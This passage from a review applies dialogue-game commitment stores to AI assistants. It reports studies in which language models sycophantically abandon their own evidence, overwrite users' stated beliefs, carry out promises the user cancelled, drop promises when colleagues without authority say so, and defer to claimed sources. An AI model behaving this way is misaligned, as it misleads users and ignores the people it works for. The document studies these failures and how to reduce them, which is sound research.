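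The preference levels therefore largely determine whom to believe. Black and Hunter imagine setting them by source, so that an established clinical guideline would outrank a small trial. That would give the right answer about antibiotics, but the theorem takes the levels as given and doesn't specify how to choose them.

Walton's inquiry dialogue and Black and Hunter's both have little or no retraction, but for different reasons. Walton's participants rarely need it because they have checked their premises in advance. Black and Hunter's agents don't need it because an entry in a store only shows that someone has put it forward or used it, and the agents weigh entries afterwards. An assistant's conversation is more like the second, because the user's claims have not been checked in advance and the assistant needs to weigh them before acting on them.

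### A list of what everyone has agreed

*An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025) presents a game for groups of medical experts, who could be people or software. Each expert has a commitment store, and the group also has an agreement store. In the worked example, a psychologist, a general practitioner and an endocrinologist discuss a 48-year-old woman with fatigue, constipation, weight gain, drowsiness and dry skin. The psychologist suspects depression, and the endocrinologist suspects an underactive thyroid.

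The game is "explanation-oriented" because it separates three requests that Hamblin's "Why p?" combines. An expert can ask for an explanation of something they accept, a justification of something they doubt, or a clarification of a term they don't understand. The difference matters for loaded questions. Someone who asks "Why do antibiotics shorten the flu?" wants an explanation and so assumes the claim is true, while someone who asks "What makes you think they do?" wants a justification.

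The stores change as follows:

1. A new observation, diagnosis, recommendation or reason goes only into the speaker's own store.
2. If another expert explicitly agrees, it goes into that expert's store and the agreement store.
3. If someone later asks for an explanation, justification or clarification of an agreed item, it leaves the agreement store.
4. If someone retracts an agreed item, it leaves both that person's store and the agreement store.
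5. When the dialogue ends, everything left in the individual stores goes into the agreement store, except for claims that conflict.

Rule 3 is a good rule for assistants. In the example, the psychologist suggests a blood test for the hormone T3, and it goes on the agreed list when the general practitioner agrees. The test comes off the list as soon as the endocrinologist asks what it is for. A claim accepted too easily into an assistant's store could be reviewed in the same way.

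Rule 5 is harder to defend. Shaheen and colleagues assume that the experts are assertive and cooperative, so anything they leave unchallenged counts as agreed. Every expert must consent before the dialogue can end, and any expert with an outstanding point can refuse. In the example, the psychologist refuses because the endocrinologist has agreed to the other blood tests but not the T3 test. But the final list also contains the psychologist's advice about walking and healthy eating, which came with the diagnosis of depression. The group abandoned that diagnosis, and nobody reconsidered the advice. The advice is harmless, but the same rule would have kept a prescription for antidepressants.

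Some of the 14 papers on communication among medical experts that Shaheen and colleagues reviewed give reasons to doubt the assumption. They attribute poor communication partly to hierarchy and heavy workloads, conditions in which people keep quiet about their doubts. A chat with an assistant also lacks the vote at the end. The user gets an answer, perhaps writes "thanks", and closes the window. If rule 5 applied at that point, an assistant that had recommended rest and water would have agreed that antibiotics shorten the flu.

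Silent agreement is hard to tell from silent disagreement. *Illusion of Alignment* (2026) tested whether language models could detect hidden disagreement in collaborative dialogues. When the models could also see the participants' inner thoughts or other private context, their F1 scores, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, rose by more than 20 points. With that context, the small model Qwen3-8B did better than every model that had only the public conversation. So the difficulty comes mostly from what the transcript leaves out, and reading it more carefully would not fully make up for that. If the assistant needs to know whether a user really accepts its explanation about viruses, it will often have to ask.

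### Models that give up their own evidence

Black and Hunter's guarantee fails if an agent keeps relevant evidence to itself, and language models sometimes do this. Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Undermines Epistemic Vigilance in Cooperative Vision-Language Tasks*, had pairs of models play spot-the-difference. Each model saw only its own image, and the two had to work out by talking whether their images were identical and, if not, how they differed. This is an almost pure inquiry, because neither model knows the answer at the start or has a position to defend. Yet the models frequently overlooked key evidence in their own images and agreed with their partner instead.

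Suppose one model says that its picture shows a red umbrella, and the other, whose picture shows a blue one, replies, "Yes, same here." Both commitment stores would then record a red umbrella, and neither would record the blue one, because neither model mentioned it. An evaluator could catch the error only by knowing what each picture showed. In ordinary use, the equivalent would be an assistant that has found a guideline on influenza but doesn't mention it because the user sounds sure.

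Some of these errors could come from misperceiving the images. Sarkar and colleagues link the errors to sycophancy using steering, which shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. They found the direction using examples of sycophancy unrelated to the picture game, and steering the models away from it reduced the errors. This is good evidence that the errors and the sycophancy in those examples have a common cause. However, a model that had only become more inclined to disagree would also report more differences, so it is important to check that a steered model still agrees when the two images are identical.

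Results from other games are more mixed. In *MT-PingEval* (2026), which also gives each player private information, Google's Gemini 2.5 models were far more likely to accept a partner's proposed answer when it was correct. But an automated rater detected sycophantic behaviour at rates of 16 to 20%, most often validating a false or unsupported premise. So a model can be careful about which final answer it accepts while accepting bad premises along the way.

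Gemini 2.5 Pro also used some form of the word "apology" in about a fifth of its eight-turn chess dialogues. In one, it apologised for an assertion and immediately made the same assertion again. Software that treated every apology as a retraction would have deleted a claim that the model was still making.

### What type of dialogue is a chat with an assistant?

Most conversations with assistants start as neither persuasion nor inquiry, which is a serious objection to borrowing rules from either type. Someone who asks which antibiotic to take for the flu is not trying to win an argument. The conversation is not an inquiry either, because Shaheen and colleagues describe inquiry as a search in which nobody is presumed to know the answer beforehand, and here the assistant already has the answer, which is that antibiotics don't work on flu.

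Information seeking is closer, but it implies that information flows in one direction, and the assistant also needs to hear about the fever. The conversation is also partly a deliberation, because the user wants to decide what to do. Walton mentions expert consultation as a further type, which is probably the best single description. In a consultation, the client is the authority on the symptoms, and the expert is the authority on the medicine. But clients also have opinions about medicine, and classifying the conversation as a consultation doesn't determine what the expert should do about those opinions.

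It is more useful to track how the dialogue type changes during the conversation. The flu chat starts as information seeking to support a decision. When the assistant corrects the premise and the user replies, "My doctor said the same," it becomes persuasion. Prakken describes nearly the same change, in which people exchanging information come to disagree about whether a source is credible. The pneumonia test ends that dispute. The user and the assistant must now work out together what is making the user ill, and then decide on treatment.

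Rules that suit one stage can do harm at the next. If the assistant is still arguing about influenza when the test result arrives, it may treat the result as another objection to overcome. Taking the user's word about the fever was reasonable, but an assistant that keeps taking the user's word for everything will give way when the user turns to pharmacology.

Walton explains several fallacies as shifts of this kind that nobody has agreed to. In a Canadian parliamentary debate in 1989, the opposition leader John Turner asked the finance minister why he did not apply a new sales tax to all the lies his party had told in the election campaign. Walton classifies this question as a personal attack that belongs in a quarrel. A user who writes, "So you're calling my doctor an idiot?" makes a similar shift. An assistant that then concedes the medical point is trying to end a quarrel with a move from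 persuasion. It could instead say that it meant no disrespect to the doctor and leave its claim about antibiotics unchanged.

In Black and Hunter's system, a record can survive such changes. Agents can open one inquiry inside another, and the same commitment stores persist throughout. An assistant's record should also persist, so that a fever reported in answer to a question is still available when the user is deciding whether to call a doctor. Each entry should also identify the kind of exchange it came from. Suppose a user who is choosing between two appointments says, "Let's assume I'll be better by Friday," and the assistant accepts this for the sake of the plan. If the user later asks whether to see a doctor at all, neither party should be able to cite the recovery as established.

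### Objections to the typology

Not everyone accepts that persuasion and inquiry are different enough to need separate rules. *Inquiry*, a book on critical thinking, argues that people who follow the rules of cooperative argument are engaged in inquiry even if they privately want to win, because they have to test their claims by reason and accept the ones with the strongest support. On this view, the difference between the two types of dialogue is mostly psychological.

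This seems right about what good arguers owe each other, and it is a useful warning against building an assistant to win arguments. But the two types of dialogue end at different points. If a user says, "OK, forget the antibiotics," a persuasion dialogue about them is over, because the user has retracted the main claim. An inquiry into how to treat the illness has only ruled out one treatment. An assistant that stopped there would have won the argument but left the user no better off, because it would not yet have mentioned antivirals.

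The types also overlap in practice. Shaheen and colleagues contrast inquiry, which seeks proof, with deliberation, which leads to a decision about action. Yet the experts in their inquiry game recommend blood tests and lifestyle changes. Shaheen and colleagues also describe earlier systems that mix the types on purpose, such as one by Bex and others that combines inquiry with persuasion for criminal investigators. Defenders can reply that Walton and Krabbe always allowed for mixed dialogues. That answers the charge that the list is too rigid, but allowing mixtures also makes the types less useful for predicting which rules apply.

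Another difficulty is that goals are partly private. Commitment stores were attractive because anyone could check them without knowing what the speakers were thinking, and sorting conversations by goal seems to require that knowledge again. Black and Hunter avoid the problem because their agents name the type of dialogue in the opening move. Users don't do this, and they may not know the type themselves. "Are you sure antibiotics don't work?" could come from someone who wants to argue or someone who wants to learn.

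An assistant often doesn't need to know whether it is in a persuasion dialogue or an inquiry dialogue. For each claim, it can check whether the other party has disputed it and whether anyone is about to act on it, both of which are usually evident from the text. "Are you sure?" contains no new evidence, so it gives the assistant no reason to retract anything. A short explanation of why antibiotics don't work on viruses is equally useful to a curious user and a sceptical one.

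## Whether a language model has commitments and keeps them apart from the user's

Argumentation theorists wrote most of their dialogue rules with people in mind. Applying the rules to an assistant assumes that an assistant can have commitments, which several philosophers and linguists deny. If they are right, the assistant's half of the record should be empty. Even if an assistant can have commitments, experiments are needed to find out whether models keep track of who holds which claim.

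### The objection

The objection has three steps:

1. A speaker is committed to a claim only if others can hold the speaker to account for it.
2. Nobody can hold a language model to account, because nothing is bad for it and because a second run may give a different answer.
3. A language model therefore has no commitments, so an assistant has nothing to keep apart from the user's.

The computational linguist David Schlangen defends the first step in his keynote talk *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?* (2025). He points out that people who assert things without good reason face consequences, from mild annoyance to the loss of their freedom, and says, "If it cannot have consequences when broken, it's not a commitment." The speaker's exposure to consequences also protects the hearer. For example, a patient who learned from a nurse that antibiotics don't treat flu can send a doubtful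 relative to the nurse for the reasons.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, support the second step by arguing that only something others can sanction can assert. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, set out the three conditions behind this requirement. People must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Chatbots meet the first condition, and training on human ratings may satisfy the second. Butlin and Viebahn think that chatbots fail the third because they have no interests. They imagine a thermometer that has a feedback button and cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It responds to criticism without being punished by it.

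Schlangen grants that there is some semblance of accountability in users being able to abandon a bad chatbot and its developer being able to retrain it, but only in aggregate. A person is a single individual who can't be restored from a backup, whereas many copies of a chatbot can run at once. If a user asks twice whether antibiotics shorten the flu and gets a "no" and a "yes", it is hard to say which answer the model is committed to.

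Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches a similar conclusion on moral grounds. When people tell each other what they know, the speaker cares about getting things right for the hearer, which is a kind of respect. In a shared project, anyone who receives such respect ought to return it. We don't owe it to language models, so they can't be showing it to us, and without it they cannot assert. The inference from what we owe a model to what it can do is weak, since an assistant might serve a user's goals reliably without the user owing it anything. Almotahari would answer that such reliability is not respect, and that the assistant passes on knowledge in a different way from people. That may be true, but a commitment store only has to show which claims a party has put forward.

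### The case for machine assertion

Williams and Bayne give three reasons to take machine assertion seriously. First, chatbots are meant partly to inform people, and people use them as they do only because the information is good often enough. Second, chatbots appear to do different things with words, since a false sentence is an error in an answer to a question but not in a short story. Third, chatbots do much of what Hamblin and others expect of people who assert things. They defend and explain their claims, mostly avoid contradicting them, and withdraw them when they turn out to lack support.

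Williams and Bayne also take the objections seriously, so they propose an intermediate category, proto-assertion. A toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "zoo!" comes close to asserting something, even though the child may only partly understand the word and has little credibility to lose. Chatbots have a different mixture of the same abilities. For example, Williams and Bayne cite experiments in which Marks and Tegmark found that patterns of internal activity in two Llama models tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting activity along these patterns made the models treat false statements as true, which suggests that models have something partly like beliefs.

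The philosopher Fintan Mallory proposes instead that users are playing a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who can speak. Williams and Bayne reply that this puts a chatbot on the same level as a calculator. Even on Mallory's view, a record of what the chatbot has claimed would make sense, because an audience can keep track of a character's claims.

### What a commitment store needs

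Hamblin defines a speaker's commitments as only what the speaker has stated or agreed to and what clearly follows from it, so the definition doesn't depend on who wins this debate. The position and the rules determine whether a chess program is in check, even though losing is not bad for it. Similarly, if an assistant writes "Antibiotics don't treat flu," the transcript and the rules of the dialogue determine that the claim goes into its commitment store.

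The first step of the objection conflates two ways of being answerable. Within a dialogue, a party that asserts something must give a reason for it when challenged or withdraw it. Outside the dialogue, the party may have to apologise or pay compensation, or may lose its job. An assistant can meet the requirements within the dialogue, which is all a commitment store needs. Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* similarly distinguishes responsiveness to norms from ownership of them. Models adjust and repair what they have said when people correct them, but they don't treat their claims as commitments for which others can hold them accountable.

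A commitment store belongs to one dialogue, so two runs that give opposite answers have two separate records. The inconsistency is a problem, but it is still clear what the model told the user in each dialogue. If a user regenerates a reply within one chat, the software should record that the new reply replaced the old one and that the user may have read both. Evaluators should also run each test several times, because one transcript shows only what the model said on that occasion.

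This reply does not answer Schlangen's complaint that the hearer is not entitled to rely on a machine's word. When a trustworthy person asserts something, the assertion is itself a reason to believe it. An entry in an assistant's store gives no such reason, and shows only what the assistant has said and would have to defend or withdraw.

It is also unclear whether models apply the norms of assertion to themselves. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Such a sentence can be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting that it is raining presents the speaker as believing it. The models mostly rated these sentences worse than ordinary ones but better than outright contradictions, as people do.

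The researchers then had the speaker, Robin, read the first half aloud from a worksheet. With reasoning switched on, the models accepted the sentence 53 percentage points more often than when Robin asserted it. For an ordinary sentence, acceptance rose by only 6 points. So most of the models can distinguish asserting a sentence from reading it aloud, which is useful for software that has to keep quotations out of its record of the speaker's commitments.

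In a further test, Zheng and colleagues asked the models what Robin could say if the evidence showed one thing and Robin believed the opposite. The models answered that Robin could assert only the belief. But when given the sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is," they judged that a person in Robin's position might say it. Their judgements as listeners were therefore inconsistent with the rule they applied to speakers. In their written reasoning, some models usually mentioned Moore, the philosopher who discovered the paradox in such sentences. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers. A model may therefore classify a user's assertions correctly without treating its own as binding.

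### Who answers for the assistant's words

If an assistant wrongly tells a user to ask for amoxicillin, it can withdraw the advice but cannot compensate the user. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr quotes the philosopher Philip Nickel, who calls it "absurd" to hold a computer system accountable for what it asserts or promises. Nickel assigns the responsibility to people or companies, or to nobody. In his example, when a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, the request she speaks is her father's.

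Williams and Bayne object that a general-purpose chatbot usually has nobody in the father's position, because no human wrote or approved the particular sentence. The comparison works better for a police department that uses AI to issue traffic fines and takes responsibility for all of them.

Löhr accepts the proxy account for simple transactions. If someone orders chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology. But Löhr also imagines an "Alexa 2.0" that adapts to its owner and whose manual warns of early mistakes. The owner asks it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon sold a working product, its engineers could not have predicted this failure, and the device cannot bear responsibility. Löhr calls this a "speech act responsibility gap". Either we broaden our idea of responsibility to include some chatbots, or we admit we have no words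 for what they do when they seem to speak.

The example depends heavily on the manual. A warning does not obviously excuse every mistake made by a product that the company chose to sell knowing it would make mistakes. The excuse that the device is still learning is also weaker for an assistant whose model retains nothing from one reply to the next. Löhr is more convincing about what the user is missing. People who assert something owe the truth to the person they are talking to, and an assistant loses nothing by apologizing.

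Germani and Spitale describe a more practical difficulty, which is that responsibility for a model's behaviour is spread across developers, platform owners, deployers and regulators, none of whom has full control. A commitment store cannot establish which of them is responsible, but it could help whoever has to decide by showing whether the assistant introduced the advice about amoxicillin or adopted a premise from the user.

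*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) proposes that an AI system should publicly assert or deny a claim only if it can produce grounds that auditors can check and the public can contest. Otherwise it would have to answer "Undetermined". A CDC page might be sufficient grounds for the claim that antibiotics don't treat flu. The assistant could not produce such grounds for the claim that the user has had a fever for three days, so it would have to attribute that claim to the user. Schlangen warns that a source supplied by a chatbot is as unreliable as the claim it is cited for, so somebody would still have to check that the page exists and supports the claim.

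### Overwriting the user's record

Suppose a user writes, "I believe that antibiotics shorten the flu," and later asks the assistant to list the user's beliefs about flu for a doctor. The list should include this belief because the doctor needs to know about it. If the assistant leaves it out or corrects it, the assistant has overwritten the user's record with its own view. In the table, p is the claim that antibiotics shorten the flu.

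| What happens | User's store | Assistant's store |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant keeps the two apart | p | not p |
| The assistant adopts the user's claim | p | p |
| The assistant overwrites the user's claim | not p, or nothing | not p |

Both errors hide a disagreement. For example, if an assistant overwrites the user's claim that antibiotics work on viruses, it may stop explaining why they don't, because its record no longer shows that the user thinks they do.

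Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, test for this error by asking models "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The right answer is yes, whether or not p is true. They later published results for 24 models and 13,000 questions in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, models from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6% less likely. The models corrected the user's facts instead of acknowledging the belief.

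The newer models correctly identified both true and false statements about 91% of the time. They also handled other people's beliefs much better than the user's, and their accuracy fell by only 1.6% when the question was about what "Mary" believed. So they can attribute a false belief to someone, but they have trouble mainly when that person is the user. One likely reason is that people who tell an assistant something false usually benefit from a correction, while Mary is not there to receive one.

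The test is artificial, because people rarely ask whether they believe what they have just said they believe. A model may reasonably treat this as a question about whether the claim is true. But the same error could matter in ordinary work. Nature Asia gives the example of mental health doctors, for whom acknowledging a patient's false belief is often important for diagnosis and treatment.

The error persists in some newer models. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* tested ten open-weight models, including Qwen 3.5 models from 2026, but no closed models such as Claude or GPT. It found a 28-point gap between true and false beliefs when the user wrote "I believe". The models acknowledged 25% of false beliefs when their written reasoning mainly checked the facts, and 76% when it did not. This comparison alone doesn't prove that fact-checking causes the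 error, so the researchers also varied the instructions. Telling the models not to check facts helped, as in the earlier version of the study. Telling them to check facts reduced the share of false beliefs they acknowledged after phrases such as "I think" from 48% to 37%.

This is a problem for developers, because the obvious instruction for preventing the adoption of false claims makes overwriting more common. The models also did worst when users were certain, which is when an accurate record would matter most. For example, a user who is certain that antibiotics shorten the flu is the one most likely to ask for them. In the five largest models, accuracy on false beliefs was at least 73% when users said they were 0 to 80% confident, but it fell by 18 to 48 points, depending on the model, when users said they were 100% confident.

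The researchers partly separated the two tasks in Llama 3.1 8B by reducing its attention to the claim while it was answering. The model then acknowledged 71% of false beliefs instead of 59%, while its accuracy at recognising the same claims as false fell only from 83% to 80%. The method did little or nothing for the other nine models.

### Who said what, inside the model

A model may distinguish the two speakers internally even when its answers mix up their beliefs. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) studied how models keep track of several people or things at once, mainly using the open model Qwen3-32B. They gave the model descriptions of eight fictional characters, each implying a trait such as patience or honesty. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to recover each character's trait at the end of every sentence.

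The probes detected two main, largely independent "slots", or ways of encoding a trait. One held the trait of the character the text was currently describing, and the other held the trait of the previous character. The same slots appeared when the user and the assistant took turns describing characters, which suggests that the model uses them to separate what it has just said from what the user has just said.

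But Bogdan and Lindsey found no slot that always belonged to the user or always to the assistant. Another slot held earlier characters described by the current speaker, so it held the user's during the user's turns and the assistant's during the assistant's turns. The words "I" and "you" also change what they refer to with the speaker, yet people can follow conversations that use them. The lack of fixed slots is therefore no evidence that the model confuses the two parties, but it does mean a developer cannot expect to find the user's commitments by reading a single fixed slot.

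The experiment also only involved mentioning things, which falls well short of being committed to them. Neither party asserted that the fictional characters existed, or accepted or disputed the other's descriptions. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that the slots might support behaviours such as sycophancy, in which a model has to handle two perspectives, but they did not test this. Researchers could do so by having a user assert a claim that the assistant accepts in one conversation and rejects in another, then checking whether probes can distinguish the two cases.

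A successful probe would not show that the model uses what the probe finds. In the original experiment, the slot for the previous character contained enough information to answer "Is anyone in the story tall?", but the model didn't use it for such questions, although it did use that slot to detect conflicts between neighbouring characters. Newer models may also work differently. Unlike most of the other models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could handle sentences such as "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food," which probably require a model to hold two such facts at once.

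### Whose word can cancel a promise

Keeping the user's commitments separate from the model's also requires tracking who may change each one. Under Hamblin's rules, a party can withdraw only its own statements, but a promise can be released by the person who received it. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, define a promise as an action that an agent owes to a particular person once some condition holds. This definition doesn't refer to beliefs or intentions, so it can be applied to a language model without settling the dispute over whether the model has them.

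In Wei and colleagues' simulated office chats, Alice asks an assistant to do something, such as booking a room once the agenda is final, and the assistant promises to do it. Later Alice, a colleague she has chosen to decide for her, another colleague, her manager or a bot cancels the request. Only Alice, her chosen delegate or someone authorised by company policy has the authority to release the assistant from its promise, which the paper calls "standing". The assistant can therefore go wrong by dropping the promise when someone without standing cancels the request, or by carrying it out after Alice has cancelled.

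The six models had different weaknesses. The small model Qwen3.5-9B booked the room in 69% of runs after Alice herself had directly cancelled. It would acknowledge the cancellation, then make the booking a few turns later when the agenda was ready. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never did this, but it dropped the promise in 89% of runs when an ordinary colleague told it to. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83%. Some models also dropped promises that nobody had cancelled, so obeying the wrong person doesn't explain every dropped promise.

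Most models were also too quick to act when a colleague reversed Alice's decision. When Alice cancelled and the colleague then told the assistant to go ahead, five of the six models did so in at least 67% of runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in only 8%. When someone else reported that Alice had cancelled, four of the models asked her about it in 10% of runs or fewer. Like "my doctor said the same", a second-hand report may be accurate but has no authority of its own.

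Standing is an issue less often in a chat with a single user, but the text may still contain instructions from other people, as in a forwarded email. The study tested promises about actions, so it doesn't show whether models would let a bystander withdraw a user's factual claim.

Wei and colleagues also tested what information would reduce these errors. Telling the models that only Alice or her delegate could release them from a promise made GPT-6.1 Sol much less likely to drop promises wrongly, but did little to stop the smaller models from carrying out cancelled ones. Reminding models at every turn of the open promise and whom they owed it to made them more likely to carry out cancelled promises in three of the four models tested. This error became less common only when the reminder also showed that the promise was no longer owed. When the models kept a ledger of this information themselves,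 the error disappeared in four of five models. GPT-6 Luna handled 49% of cases correctly with a written policy on who could cancel a promise, and 83% with both the policy and the ledger.

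## When the assistant should accept what the user says

Separate commitment stores record who holds each claim, but they don't determine when the assistant should copy a claim from the user's store into its own. An assistant that never copied anything would avoid the false claim about antibiotics, but it would also ignore the test that shows pneumonia. The assistant needs an acceptance rule to determine when one party should take on the other's claim. Most of the dialogue systems described so far either treat silence as acceptance or, like Prakken's, let a party concede whenever it chooses.

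### Three attitudes to a claim

*Properties and complexity of some formal inter-agent dialogues* (Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, 2003) describes software agents that have a separate move for accepting a claim, much like Walton and Krabbe's explicit concession. Each agent has an "acceptance attitude" that determines when it may make this move.

An argument for a claim is a consistent set of premises that entails the claim, every one of which is needed for the entailment. One argument undercuts another if its conclusion contradicts one of the other's premises. As in Black and Hunter's system, an argument's strength depends on the preference levels of its premises, with 1 the strongest. An argument is acceptable if it is stronger than every argument that undercuts it, or if other acceptable arguments defeat those it is not stronger than.

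The hearer can build arguments from its own beliefs and from anything in the speaker's store. Once the speaker has asserted p, the three attitudes work as follows:

- A credulous agent can accept p if there is any argument for it.
- A cautious agent can accept p if there is an argument for it and no stronger argument for "not p".
- A skeptical agent can accept p only if there is an acceptable argument for it.

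Suppose the user claims, "Antibiotics will help me." Four arguments may bear on this.

| Argument | Conclusion | Level |
|---|---|---|
| A. My doctor recommended antibiotics to me, and whatever my doctor recommends helps. | Antibiotics will help | 3 |
| B. You have influenza, and antibiotics do not help with influenza. | Antibiotics will not help | 2 |
| C. A laboratory test found no influenza, and the test is reliable. | You do not have influenza | 1 |
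| D. The recommendation you are quoting was written for another patient. | Your doctor did not recommend antibiotics to you | 1 |

The attitudes give different answers depending on which of these arguments the assistant has. (As in Parsons and colleagues' proofs, the user's bare claim does not count as an argument for itself here.)

| Arguments available | Credulous | Cautious | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|---|
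| A | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| A and B | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| A, B and C | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| A and D | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

In the third row, the cautious agent sees that B is stronger than A but doesn't consider that C has already refuted B. In the last row, it accepts that antibiotics will help because nothing shows that they won't, even though the claim's only support has been refuted. The skeptical agent follows the chain of arguments in both cases. Parsons and colleagues prove more generally that a credulous agent can accept everything the other two can, while the cautious and skeptical agents can each accept some claims that the other can't.

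The definition of "cautious" also changed between versions of the work. In Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2002), *An analysis of formal inter-agent dialogues*, a cautious agent could accept a claim with no argument for it, as long as it had no stronger argument against it. An assistant with that attitude would accept claims most readily on the subjects it knew least about, because it would have few arguments against them.

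Even the skeptical attitude depends on what the agent knows. In the third row, a skeptical agent accepts that antibiotics will help because the doctor's word is the only remaining argument, which is weak support for taking a drug. Parsons and colleagues point out that careful agents can be misled when they lack the information to check a claim. Their system also has no move for retracting what an agent has accepted.

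An assistant with any of the three attitudes can accept the user's report of three days of fever, provided nothing contradicts it. If the assistant asks why it should believe the report, the user can only repeat it, but that is enough because the system allows a basic fact to serve as its own support.

### How strong is a claim?

The answers in the table depend heavily on the levels. If "whatever my doctor recommends helps" were at level 1, A would defeat B, and even a skeptical assistant would accept the claim about antibiotics. Parsons and colleagues assume that both agents agree on the levels and that the levels never change. But a user who trusts their doctor completely and an assistant that trusts medical guidelines disagree about the levels.

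One way to set the levels is by the reliability of the source. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, divide reliability into competence, which is whether the source knows the answer, and motive, which is whether it wants to help. For motive, they use a model from psychology in which a speaker chooses what to recommend by weighing two payoffs:

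R = λR<sub>L</sub> + (1 − λ)R<sub>S</sub>

R<sub>L</sub> is what the listener gains, R<sub>S</sub> is what the speaker gains, and λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for pure self-interest to 1 for pure altruism. A sensible listener considers why the speaker made the recommendation. If a stranger earns $1,000 by recommending a treatment, the recommendation is weak evidence that the treatment works. It would be stronger evidence coming from a close friend with nothing to gain.

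Language models can do this in simple cases. In short scenarios about finance, property and medicine, the judgements of models without extended reasoning correlated above 0.78 with the psychological model's predictions, compared with 0.32 to 0.72 for reasoning models. But when Wu and colleagues used 300 real sponsorship segments from YouTube videos, the correlations fell below 0.2. A prompt that drew attention to the speaker's intentions and incentives brought the models' judgements considerably closer to the predictions. The models therefore had some ability to judge motives but often failed to use it when the text contained distractions, as a long chat with a patient usually does.

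The burden of proof determines the outcome when opposing arguments are equally strong. By definition, a cautious agent may accept a claim in a tie, because the argument against it is no stronger. But in Parsons and colleagues' persuasion dialogue, where the hearer can answer a claim by asserting the opposite, the persuader fails if the arguments tie. This rule is right for the claim that antibiotics shorten the flu, since the user wants the assistant to change a well-founded view. But whoever doubts the user's report of three days of fever should bear the burden of proof, as someone challenging a presumption does.

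Users know their own sensations and history better than the assistant does. Because of this first-person authority, the level should depend on the claim as well as the speaker. "The tablets gave me a rash" deserves a high level because the user saw the rash. "I'm allergic to penicillin" is partly a diagnosis, and the user could be wrong about the cause. The assistant should still take the allergy into account when it discusses treatment for pneumonia, because ignoring a real allergy could be dangerous. How much support a claim needs therefore also depends on the consequences of being wrong, which are not part of any of the three attitudes.

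### The same false claim from different sources

Shapira and colleagues tested how models weigh sources. They gave multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, to two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). For each model, they kept the questions it answered correctly and added one sentence supporting a wrong answer, which another model had picked as the most plausible mistake. They kept the wrong answer the same but varied its source, which could be the user ("I believe the answer is..."), a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

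Claims from credible sources changed the models' answers far more often than the user's own belief did. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt stated a higher accuracy for it (20%, 50% or 90%). The user did have some special influence, since an unsupported claim changed answers more often when it came from the user than when it came from someone without credentials.

The models were particularly likely to follow an answer that the lookup tool returned, but most were nearly as likely to follow a user who only said that the tool had returned it. If the same is true of second-hand reports from doctors, a user who adds "my doctor said the same" gains much of a doctor's influence, although the assistant has only the user's word that the doctor said it.

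Shapira and colleagues then had the user and a credible source each support a different wrong answer. When the models changed their answers, they adopted the source's answer more often than the user's, in many cases by a large margin.

Another experiment tested whether the models were trying to please their audience. In one version, the prompt told the model that the user would see its answer and could respond. In the other, it said that only an independent grader would see the answer. The user's false claim had a similar effect in both. The models could distinguish the two versions, since they could answer questions about who would see the reply and used that information in a side task where the best choice depended on it.

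The researchers also compared how often models adopted a position when it came from the user versus a credible source. In half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggested answer was right, so switching to the suggested answer would correct the error.

| Model | Adopts the user's position | Adopts a credible source's position |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
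| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 hardly distinguishes between the two sources, with a gap of 6 points against Sonnet 5's 20, though it would look much better than Sonnet 5 on a test of sycophancy alone. It seems to resist the user mainly because it rarely changes its answer for either source. This may be partly because it is more confident in its answers.

To rule out such differences between models, Shapira and colleagues also tried to reduce sycophancy within each model. They used system prompts that told the model to question the user's claims, and added steering in open-weight models. These measures reduced adoption of both the user's position and the source's. The two reductions correlated at 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open-weight ones.

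Some of that reduction may be reasonable. Except for the tool results, the credible source appeared in the user's message, as in "A professor who teaches this subject says the answer is...". A model told to treat the user's claims as unproven has some reason to doubt that the professor said so. The damage to unrelated tasks is harder to excuse. One of the prompts told the model to avoid being overly agreeable and to gently point out errors. It reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU, a set of ordinary exam questions, from 57% to 36%.

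### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

The pruning experiment looked for a common cause inside two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It had four steps:

1. The researchers collected 512 examples in which the model gave way to an unsupported claim or doubt from the user.
2. For each weight w, they estimated how much less likely those replies would become if w were zero. The estimate is −w × ∂ℓ/∂w, where ℓ is the model's loss on the reply.
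3. They excluded the weights that mattered most for neutral questions and general instructions.
4. They set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights that remained to zero, which is about one in ten million.

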